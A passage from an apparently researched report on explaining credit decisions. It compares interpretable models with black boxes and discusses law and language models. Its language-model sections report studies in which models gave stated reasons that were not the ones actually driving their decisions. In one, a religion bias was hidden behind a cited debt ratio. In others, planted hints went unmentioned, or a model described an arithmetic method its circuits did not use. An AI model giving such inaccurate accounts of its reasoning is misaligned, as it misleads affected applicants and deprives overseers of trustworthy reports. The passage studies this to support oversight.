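| Tables with fewer than about 2,000 rows | Additive model with a few chosen interactions | Often none against boosted trees; foundation models are still ahead |
| Precise measurements with many interactions | Additive model | Large |
| Images | Prototype or concept network | Up to a few percentage points, with part of the network still opaque |
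| Text | Word weights | Small for simple sorting, very large for most other tasks |

Datasets of the same type still differ, as the coupon data show, so a lender should train both an interpretable model and a black box on its own past applications and compare them on loans from a later period. In consumer credit, any gain in accuracy from the black box will usually be too small to be a strong reason for keeping it.

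## Can large language models be explained or made interpretable?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one piece at a time. Unlike the other black boxes, it can generate an explanation when someone asks why it refused a loan. The explanation is usually fluent and plausible, but it may not be faithful. The model generates it like any other text, and nothing in that process forces it to match what led to the decision.

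### A model that writes its own refusal letter

Suppose a lender gives a language model the file of the applicant with a steady income and high debt. The model refuses the loan and writes a letter giving "high debt" as the reason. With the loan formula, anyone could check this reason by changing D from 0 to 1. The language model has no such formula, and it might have approved a slightly different file with the same debt.

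Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 artificial applications. The models wrote out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before deciding. The researchers made pairs of applications that differed in one respect and looked for differences that shifted approvals but that the models rarely gave as a reason. One pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one application, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, arguing that good credit outweighed the same ratio. It didn't give religion as a reason in either case.

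Across all applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed. Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone. Because these effects are small, most refusals had nothing to do with religion or gender, but an applicant can't tell from the letter whether theirs did. Some of the pairs were odd, such as a Hispanic name with a Hindu affiliation, so the measured effects may not be due to religion alone.

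Small language models can also give wrong explanations of how an input generally affects their predictions. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three of them predict loan defaults without training on past loans. Gemma-2-9B's explanation was that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but its SHAP values showed that high ratios raised its predicted chance of repayment. The three models were also less accurate than boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.67 against 0.73.

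Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether models change their choice when their stated reason for rejecting an option is removed. Small open models answered questions about films by choosing among several short profiles, then named a fact they said was missing from a profile they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one group of models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but in a second group it didn't.

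### Tests with planted hints

Researchers can't see a language model's true reasons, but they can introduce a known influence on its answers and check whether its explanations mention it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, the written reasoning never mentioned the position and instead defended whatever answer the model had chosen.

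Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a claim that an expert favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the design with 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It isn't clear that models have become more faithful, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study, and Young used more explicit hints and more lenient judging. The rate was 79.4% when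 the hint was a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer users see. A rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A refusal letter is a final answer, so the applicant might get a less complete account than the lender's records contain.

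Larger and newer models still leave things out of their written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro. They planted signs of the user's views, for example on resettling refugees, and counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views. Every model recorded this less often when the signs came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded this less often when they had to infer the views from raw emails or notes than when they read a summary. The test concerned users' opinions rather than facts about applicants, but a lending system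 would also use tools to fetch bank statements and credit files.

Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how far answers depended on individual written steps in 16 leading models. On school mathematics, 88% of o4-mini's steps were necessary, compared with less than 18% for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4. A model can probably decide on a short loan file without writing out its reasoning, so the reasoning it does write deserves less trust in lending.

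### True reasons and bad advice

An explanation can be accurate without helping the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied this with decisions that a language model explains but doesn't make. The decisions came from seven sets of written rules, four for access to computer systems and three for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Twenty models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, received the rules, a request and its refusal, and had to explain the refusal in two to four sentences.

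In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets were too high and cited the right regulation. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused because it owned a suitable home.

Arunkumar counts an explanation as giving recourse if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. The explanation must therefore cite at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal. In six of the seven rule systems, for at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons, no single correct reason was enough to give recourse.

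| Models | Explanations that gave recourse, refusals with several reasons |
|---|---|
| Open, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23 to 70% |
| Open, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44 to 97% |
| Five Anthropic and OpenAI models | 92 to 99% |

The five strongest models averaged 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. The cases were random combinations of facts, so these rates don't show how often real applicants get useless advice.

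GPT-6 Luna, acting as a judge, rated whether the reasons stated in the explanations were true. It gave 84% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, and these ratings barely separated useful explanations from useless ones (AUC 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing). When it instead judged whether acting on the explanation would work, its AUC was 0.97.

Asking the models for every applicable rule improved the results of all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking what the person should change did not help. Three small models given that instruction usually proposed something specific, but following their advice exactly would have reversed only 17 to 21% of the refusals. Many people could not have changed the outcome. In 86% of the public housing cases with several reasons for refusal, facts the applicant couldn't reasonably change were enough for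 a refusal. Arunkumar did not measure whether the models would tell such applicants that no change could help.

### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the computation itself instead of relying on the model's account of it. At each step, a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list a from a large dictionary of patterns:

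a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where almost all the z values are zero. Each pattern d is called a feature, and people or another language model name it by reading the texts in which its z is large. To find a circuit, researchers trace how some features raise or lower others on the way to the output, then switch features off to test whether the output changes as expected. This is still post-hoc explanation, because a separate method produces it after training, the rebuilt activations are approximate, and the names are interpretations.

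The method can reveal when a model's account of its own reasoning is wrong. Barez and colleagues describe how Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the circuit worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, but the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one when asked how it had found the answer. In another case, a trigonometry prompt included a hint that the answer was 4. The written solution looked like a normal derivation, but the circuit showed that the model had worked backwards from 4 to find an intermediate value that fit.

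It is less clear that such tools help with everyday behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected responses to ordinary prompts and ran experiments to find their causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which changes to a prompt would alter a response. Its predictions were no better when it had any of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, than when it had only the conversation.

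The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that the first caused the second. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that switch features off, because those come close to running the experiment. The result is therefore not evidence against circuits. The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

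The study also tested whether a model has special knowledge of its own reasons. Two small models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, but neither predicted its own answers better than the other model did after training on the same data. This is a reason to trust a model's explanation of its own answers about as much as an outsider's guess.

For now, mechanistic interpretability is more useful to a lender's staff than to an applicant. It could show staff that a model represents an applicant's religion while processing an application, which would be a good reason to run further tests. It can't yet routinely provide a verified reason for an individual applicant's rejection.

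### Language models built to be read

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) changes the model during training, before anyone tries to explain it. The training program keeps only the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero, so each unit has few connections. On simple test tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers tested the circuits by replacing parts of the network with their average activity, and found that the circuits were both necessary and sufficient for the model's behaviour on these tasks.

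Making a model sparser makes it easier to understand but worse at its tasks. A larger sparse model can be both easier to understand and more capable, but training one takes substantially more computing power than training an ordinary model, and keeping its circuits readable is hard beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro has tens of thousands of times as many parameters. OpenAI has also trained sparse models with "bridges" that translate between their activations and those of an existing ordinary model. An explanation obtained this way would again be a post-hoc explanation of the ordinary model.

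Concept-bottleneck language models, like their image counterparts, base their outputs on named concepts. Chung-En Sun and colleagues presented a version in 2024 that classified texts about as accurately as ordinary models. A lender could use one to score an applicant's letter on concepts such as "recent job loss" and show how much each affected the result. As with image models, the applicant could dispute a concept but not see how the network arrived at it. Generating text is harder because no short list of concepts determines the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a second set of unnamed units, whose contents people can't interpret.

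### Keeping the decision out of the language model

A lender can avoid much of the problem by making the decision with an additive model or written rules and using a language model only to word the explanation. When Arunkumar gave three small language models the full list of reasons, computed from the rules, about 95% of their explanations gave recourse.

A lender that uses a language model to write refusal letters still has to check them. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that a fluent credit explanation with no basis in the data can be more persuasive than the correct one. In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned another model's SHAP values into a refusal letter, and the letter reported the values, signs and ranking correctly. It also advised the applicant to ask for a loan of about 18 months. SHAP values can't confirm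 that this would change the decision, but the lender could find out by running the scoring model on an 18-month loan before sending the letter.

If the language model does make the decision, the lender can rerun the application with one fact changed. The answers can vary, so the lender needs to run each version many times. The model might approve the application 27 of 30 times with low debt and 2 of 30 with high debt. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations, with 5 to 15 such experiments each, cost about one or two dollars. The reruns would give the applicant a tested counterfactual, but they would not reveal the influence of facts that the lender didn't change.

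## Do explanations achieve what the laws want from them?

Explainability laws aim to help people understand and contest decisions, and to help human overseers catch a system's mistakes. Even a faithful explanation can fail at all three. In experiments, explanations often help people predict what a simple model will do, but they rarely help overseers notice that a model is wrong. They help a refused applicant contest a decision only for certain kinds of error. Several researchers have concluded that the law should require something other than explanations, and Rudin thinks it should sometimes require an interpretable model.

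### Understanding a decision

For *The explanation dialogues*, Laura State and colleagues showed legal experts several explanations of a refused loan. They contacted about thirty GDPR specialists and received nine completed questionnaires and conducted six interviews. The lender's model was a random forest trained on German credit records, and it was 81.5% accurate. Every expert saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of if-then rules from LORE.

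Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The chart for the whole model did worst, and one expert couldn't see how anyone would build a case from it. Another called the SHAP chart for the individual "too difficult for me". The counterfactuals did somewhat better. A small majority thought a customer could use them to contest the refusal, though not to check whether it was lawful and fair. The experts judged each method for two customers, one whom the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one it had wrongly classed that way, and their answers hardly differed.

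Nine people are too few to rank the methods, and they were guessing how an average bank customer would cope. Some of their complaints were also about presentation. Several wanted plain text instead of a chart, and a lender could easily provide that.

The study measured how well people felt they understood, which can differ from how well they actually understood. In 2022 Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne asked 127 volunteers to predict the output of an app that judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Volunteers who read counterfactual explanations predicted better than those who read none, but no better than those who read ordinary causal explanations. They were still more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more. *The explanation dialogues* cites a 2023 survey which found that researchers had tested only about a fifth of explanation methods on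 users.

Readable models do well on prediction tests if they are small. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people used a linear model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. In the first, 1,250 participants got a model with either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everybody. Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what it would be.

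People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed best. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, people who saw all eight weights guessed worse than those who saw none. A refused applicant would probably learn more from a short scorecard than from dozens of accurate weights.

### Catching mistakes

In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a simple model's weights helped people correct its mistakes. The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw the weights corrected these prices less than people who saw only the prediction. Seeing the weights also didn't make people follow the model's good predictions more closely, although the model was generally more accurate than they were.

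The later experiments suggest that this happened because the weights took up attention that people needed for the apartment itself. When participants had to write down their own estimate before seeing the model, those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a line of text pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. A lender could apply both remedies cheaply by asking loan officers for their own view first and flagging unusual applications.

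These participants were members of the public doing a short online task. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues instead tested 457 US hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with sudden breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the prediction. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate.

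| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| From an ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| From a biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm from a biased model by only about two points, which could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be biased in this way, so training might help more than the heat maps did. More informative explanations might also do better.

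Studies that pool many experiments have reached similar results. Max Schemmer and colleagues found in 2022 that people made better decisions with AI advice and explanations than on their own, but no better than with the advice alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. Explanations made no significant difference to that gap.

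Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found exceptions in five studies, published in 2023, in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI partner that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind reliance on the partner when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. By that logic, a loan officer needs reasons that can be checked quickly against the file, such as "three missed payments since March". An officer shown only a bar marked −20 next to the word "debt" would have nothing to look up.

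### Which errors a counterfactual reveals

Huang and Grote ask what information a person needs to contest a decision. By their standard, the information must show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, but need not prove the decision wrong. They then examine whether a counterfactual explanation would meet this standard for several kinds of error.

One kind is discrimination. Kyle Behm, a US job applicant with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. A useful counterfactual would tell him that he would have got an interview with better test results. He would still have to show that his illness had affected the results and had little to do with the work. But a counterfactual about work experience could be just as true, and if the employer sent him that one instead, he would learn nothing about the test.

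The employer could also miss the problem by testing one characteristic at a time. A black woman might still be rejected if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accepted if both were changed. To rule this out, someone has to test race and sex together as well as separately. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan patient whom a model flags as likely to develop chronic fatigue because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. The patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that often leaves people with too much iron. The explanation "If you were not vegan, you would not be at high risk" would expose the mistake only to someone who knows why vegans are at risk and why this patient is different.

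The remaining kind of error is wrong data. If a bank has recorded an applicant's debt incorrectly, a counterfactual reveals this only if it includes debt. Showing the applicant the whole file is a more reliable way to find the mistake, and the GDPR's ordinary right of access already provides for that.

| Ground for contesting | When a counterfactual helps | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | If it changes the right characteristic or combination | Letting the person choose what to test |
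| A general pattern that doesn't fit the person | If the person knows why it doesn't fit | Advice from someone who knows the field |
| Wrong data | If it mentions the wrong entry | Showing the person their file |

Advice on getting a loan next time should mention things the applicant can change, such as debt, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as race or age. One counterfactual can't provide both, and a lender that sends only one will probably send the advice. The Court of Justice suggested a counterfactual in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but didn't settle which data the company should vary.

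Huang and Grote would therefore let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with a case worker to help them choose. The refused loan applicant could ask what would have happened with another postcode or another age. The limit is meant to stop people from copying the model or extracting private information from it, but it also lowers their chance of finding an error. Case workers would also cost money. Huang and Grote support their proposal with examples rather than trials, so nobody knows how many wrong decisions it would uncover.

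### Lenders with something to hide

Most research on explanations assumes that whoever provides one wants it to be informative. This is a fair assumption about a developer looking for bugs. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out that it doesn't hold for a bank that has refused a loan, since the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank. The bank therefore has a reason to choose an explanation that is hard to contest.

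Post-hoc methods give a lender plenty of choice in how to explain a decision. In the loan example, the SHAP value for debt can be 0 or −50, depending on whom the lender compares the applicant with, and an auditor who recalculated either number would find nothing wrong. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the German finance institute SAFE, describes how a lender could choose background data that make the influence of gender look smaller. The lender could also pick counterfactuals that put the responsibility on the applicant, such as a higher income or a longer credit history.

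Bordt and colleagues doubt that testing the explanations would solve this. An outsider who sees only the decision and the explanation can at most check that they are consistent. One who can query the model doesn't need the lender's explanation, because testing the decisions directly is more useful. Bordt and colleagues conclude that local post-hoc explanations are pointless or even harmful when the two sides' interests conflict.

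The experts in *The explanation dialogues* were less worried. In the questionnaire they saw no conflict between the bank's interests and the customer's, though opinions in the interviews were divided. But the study assumed that the bank's explanations were honest, and the questionnaire asked the experts to answer as the bank's legal adviser.

Regulators could limit the lender's freedom by fixing some of the choices. For example, they could require every lender to compare refused applicants with people who narrowly passed, as the commentary on Regulation B already suggests. That would stop a lender from reporting 0 for debt in the loan example. It would leave other settings open, such as how to treat correlated inputs, and regulators would have to update the requirements as methods change. An interpretable model also leaves the lender some choice about which reasons to report, but anyone who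 can see the model can check that choice.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

A company that wants to comply still has to pick a method. The marks out of five that Sovrano and colleagues gave ten post-hoc methods are meant to help with this. For Article 86, the total is the average of three ratings between 0 and 1. SHAP got 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for simplicity:

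(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80.

Anchors came second with 0.68. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to build a set of rules, scored 0.67. The same formula gives 0.67 for DiCE and 0.40 for LIME.

SHAP leads because it got full marks for including every input that influenced the output and no others. Those marks are generous, given that SHAP did little better than chance in earlier experiments at predicting whether raising an input would raise a neural network's output. If each mark were a three instead of a five, SHAP's total would fall to 0.67 and Anchors would lead. Sovrano and colleagues checked that their ranking holds under small changes in the legal weights, but this doesn't show whether it would hold under different marks. They also left out interpretable models that make the decision themselves, so a lender can't use the scores to decide whether to use a post-hoc method at all.

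### What "actually applied" demands

A lender that uses a post-hoc method must also meet the Court of Justice's requirement that companies explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. The Court seems to have chosen the word "actually" deliberately. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), quotes a later paragraph in which the Court again refers to the result of the "actual" profiling.

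The methods meet this demand to different degrees. A LIME surrogate that gives the refused applicant 50 points instead of 40 describes a calculation the lender never made. SHAP values can be exactly right about the model, but they are computed by averaging over other applicants, which is not how the lender reached its decision. They summarise the effects of the lender's procedure without describing its steps. A counterfactual doesn't describe the steps either, but the Court suggested that a counterfactual might be enough.

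Since the Court also rejected detailed step-by-step descriptions, a sensible reading is that a company may simplify its procedure but may not describe a different one. It should at least be able to show that the reason it gives holds in the real model. If the letter gives debt as the reason, the lender can rerun the application with low debt and check whether the score changes as stated. This test catches false reasons, but it doesn't catch a true reason that the lender chose because it was convenient.

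Bauer and colleagues report that in 2025 a German court, the Regional Court of Bayreuth, ordered a credit bureau to give more precise numbers by disclosing the weight of each piece of data and what the score would have been without it. The score without a piece of data depends on how the program treats the missing entry. If the lender ignores the refused applicant's debt, the score stays at 40 if the program treats a missing entry as high debt, rises to 90 if it treats it as low debt, and rises to 65 if it averages the two. Either of the higher scores would have got the applicant the loan.

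Some explanations may also conflict with data protection law. SHAP needs a background dataset of other people's records, and the GDPR lets companies use personal data only for purposes compatible with the original one. A bureau that collected data to train a model can't assume that it may also use the data to write explanations. Bauer and colleagues call this a compliance trap, but they note that the Bayreuth court and the Court of Justice both seem to take for granted that such calculations are allowed. A lender that reads its reasons directly from a scorecard largely avoids the problem.

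### Justification instead of explanation

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that these questions about methods miss what the applicant needs. Like the philosopher Maya Krishnan, he separates what caused a decision from what justifies it. A judge has to state the facts, cite the law and connect the two, and Górski thinks a bank that refuses a loan should do something similar. Lists of weights were designed for developers. A bank that sends one to a customer complies with the law on paper, but the customer learns nothing they can use. Górski calls this "regulatory fiction".

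He bases this partly on the Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles borrowers to an explanation of the "significance and effects" of automated processing as well as its logic. The directive also requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances. A lender might truthfully explain that an applicant lost points because of their friends on a social network, but it would have much more trouble justifying this under the directive.

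Górski also compares a credit score with expert evidence. Polish courts usually follow their experts, but a judge can't justify a ruling merely by saying that the expert decided the case. By the same reasoning, a bank shouldn't be able to say only that the credit bureau's score was too low.

The proposal's weakness is that a bank can write a convincing justification for almost any refusal. Suppose the model refused someone because of their postcode, but the bank's letter cites their debt and the lending rules. The justification might be legally sound, and another lender might have refused the loan for that reason, but this lender didn't. Górski suggests that language models could draft such justifications, constrained by logical rules. That makes the problem more pressing, because language models write persuasive reasons so easily. The Court's word "actually" seems to exclude a justification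 unconnected to the model. An applicant needs to know both what lowered the score and whether the lender was entitled to count it.

### Should the law require interpretable models?

Rudin would avoid many of these difficulties by replacing black boxes with interpretable models. Her stronger proposal would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would let a company use a black box but require it to publish how accurate the best interpretable alternatives are, so that customers and regulators could judge whether the black box was worth using. On FICO's credit records, such a report would have shown that an additive model was as accurate as boosted trees.

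The ban raises the question of who has to look for the interpretable model. A company that wants to keep its black box has little reason to search hard, and could stop after logistic regression without trying an additive model. Nobody else can search properly without the company's data. The reporting duty has the same weakness, since a half-hearted search produces a misleading report. A regulator could respond by listing the methods a company must try and checking some of the results itself.

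The law would also have to define "interpretable". An additive model with 4,456 terms satisfies most technical definitions, yet nobody can read all of it. The apartment experiments suggest that showing people even eight weights can do more harm than good. A useful rule would probably have to limit the model's size, and that would make it harder to match the black box's accuracy.

Another objection is that requiring interpretable models would reduce accuracy. Bauer and colleagues argue that simple models sort borrowers coarsely and work worst for people with short credit histories, such as young adults and recent migrants. A complex model that uses other kinds of data may identify some of them as good risks, although the reasons would be hard to explain to them. They cite Rudin in support of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but she is the best-known critic of that idea, and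 the evidence from consumer credit mostly supports her. Neither of her proposals would force a lender to accept a less accurate model. Their concern about particular groups is harder to dismiss, because two models can be equally accurate overall while one is less accurate for migrants. Any comparison required by law should therefore report accuracy for such groups separately.

Readable models may also be easier to game. Huang and Grote note that people who know how a model works can adjust their data to suit it, and that those who are already well off can do this most easily. Rudin replies that a score people can game was probably badly designed, because a good score would improve only when the person became a better credit risk. That is a high standard for any lender to meet. Opaque models can be gamed too, since any truthful advice on how to get a loan shows people what to adjust.

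Some critics would rather audit the results, which a regulator can do without understanding the model. Bordt and colleagues think that means such as audits can often achieve the goals behind explanation duties better. But they write that if society is unwilling to leave the owner of a black box any discretion, the only solution is to forbid the black box and use interpretable or otherwise constrained models. Audits also do little for an individual whose file wrongly includes someone else's debt.

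BEUC wants official guidelines under which companies explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A company that thinks it owes no explanation would have to say why within a short deadline. BEUC also wants a clear route from an unsatisfactory explanation under Article 86 to a complaint to the authorities under Article 85, and new legislation if the guidelines aren't enough. It doesn't ask for interpretable models. Its proposals would help people who don't know they can ask for an explanation, but they wouldn't make the explanations more accurate, except where a complaint led an authority to look at the model.

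The SAFE white paper proposes an independent intermediary that would hold each lender's model and training data in confidence. It would give applicants a report on their own case and regulators a report on the whole model. The lender could then no longer pick the explanation that suited it, and wouldn't have to show applicants its trade secrets. Bauer and colleagues think courts need this help because they often lack the technical knowledge to decide what a meaningful explanation is. In Germany, a company also can't show a civil court its secrets without the other side seeing them.

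The intermediary could be a public agency or a business. An agency might be slow and short of experts, while a business would depend on fees from the lenders it examined. The intermediary's reports would still be post-hoc explanations, and the white paper recommends labeling them as such. In one of its examples, a report tells an applicant that saving another $1,000 would "likely" have led to approval. An intermediary that held the model could rerun the application with the extra $1,000 to check. It could also do the searching that Rudin's reporting duty requires, by training interpretable models on the lender's data and publishing their accuracy.
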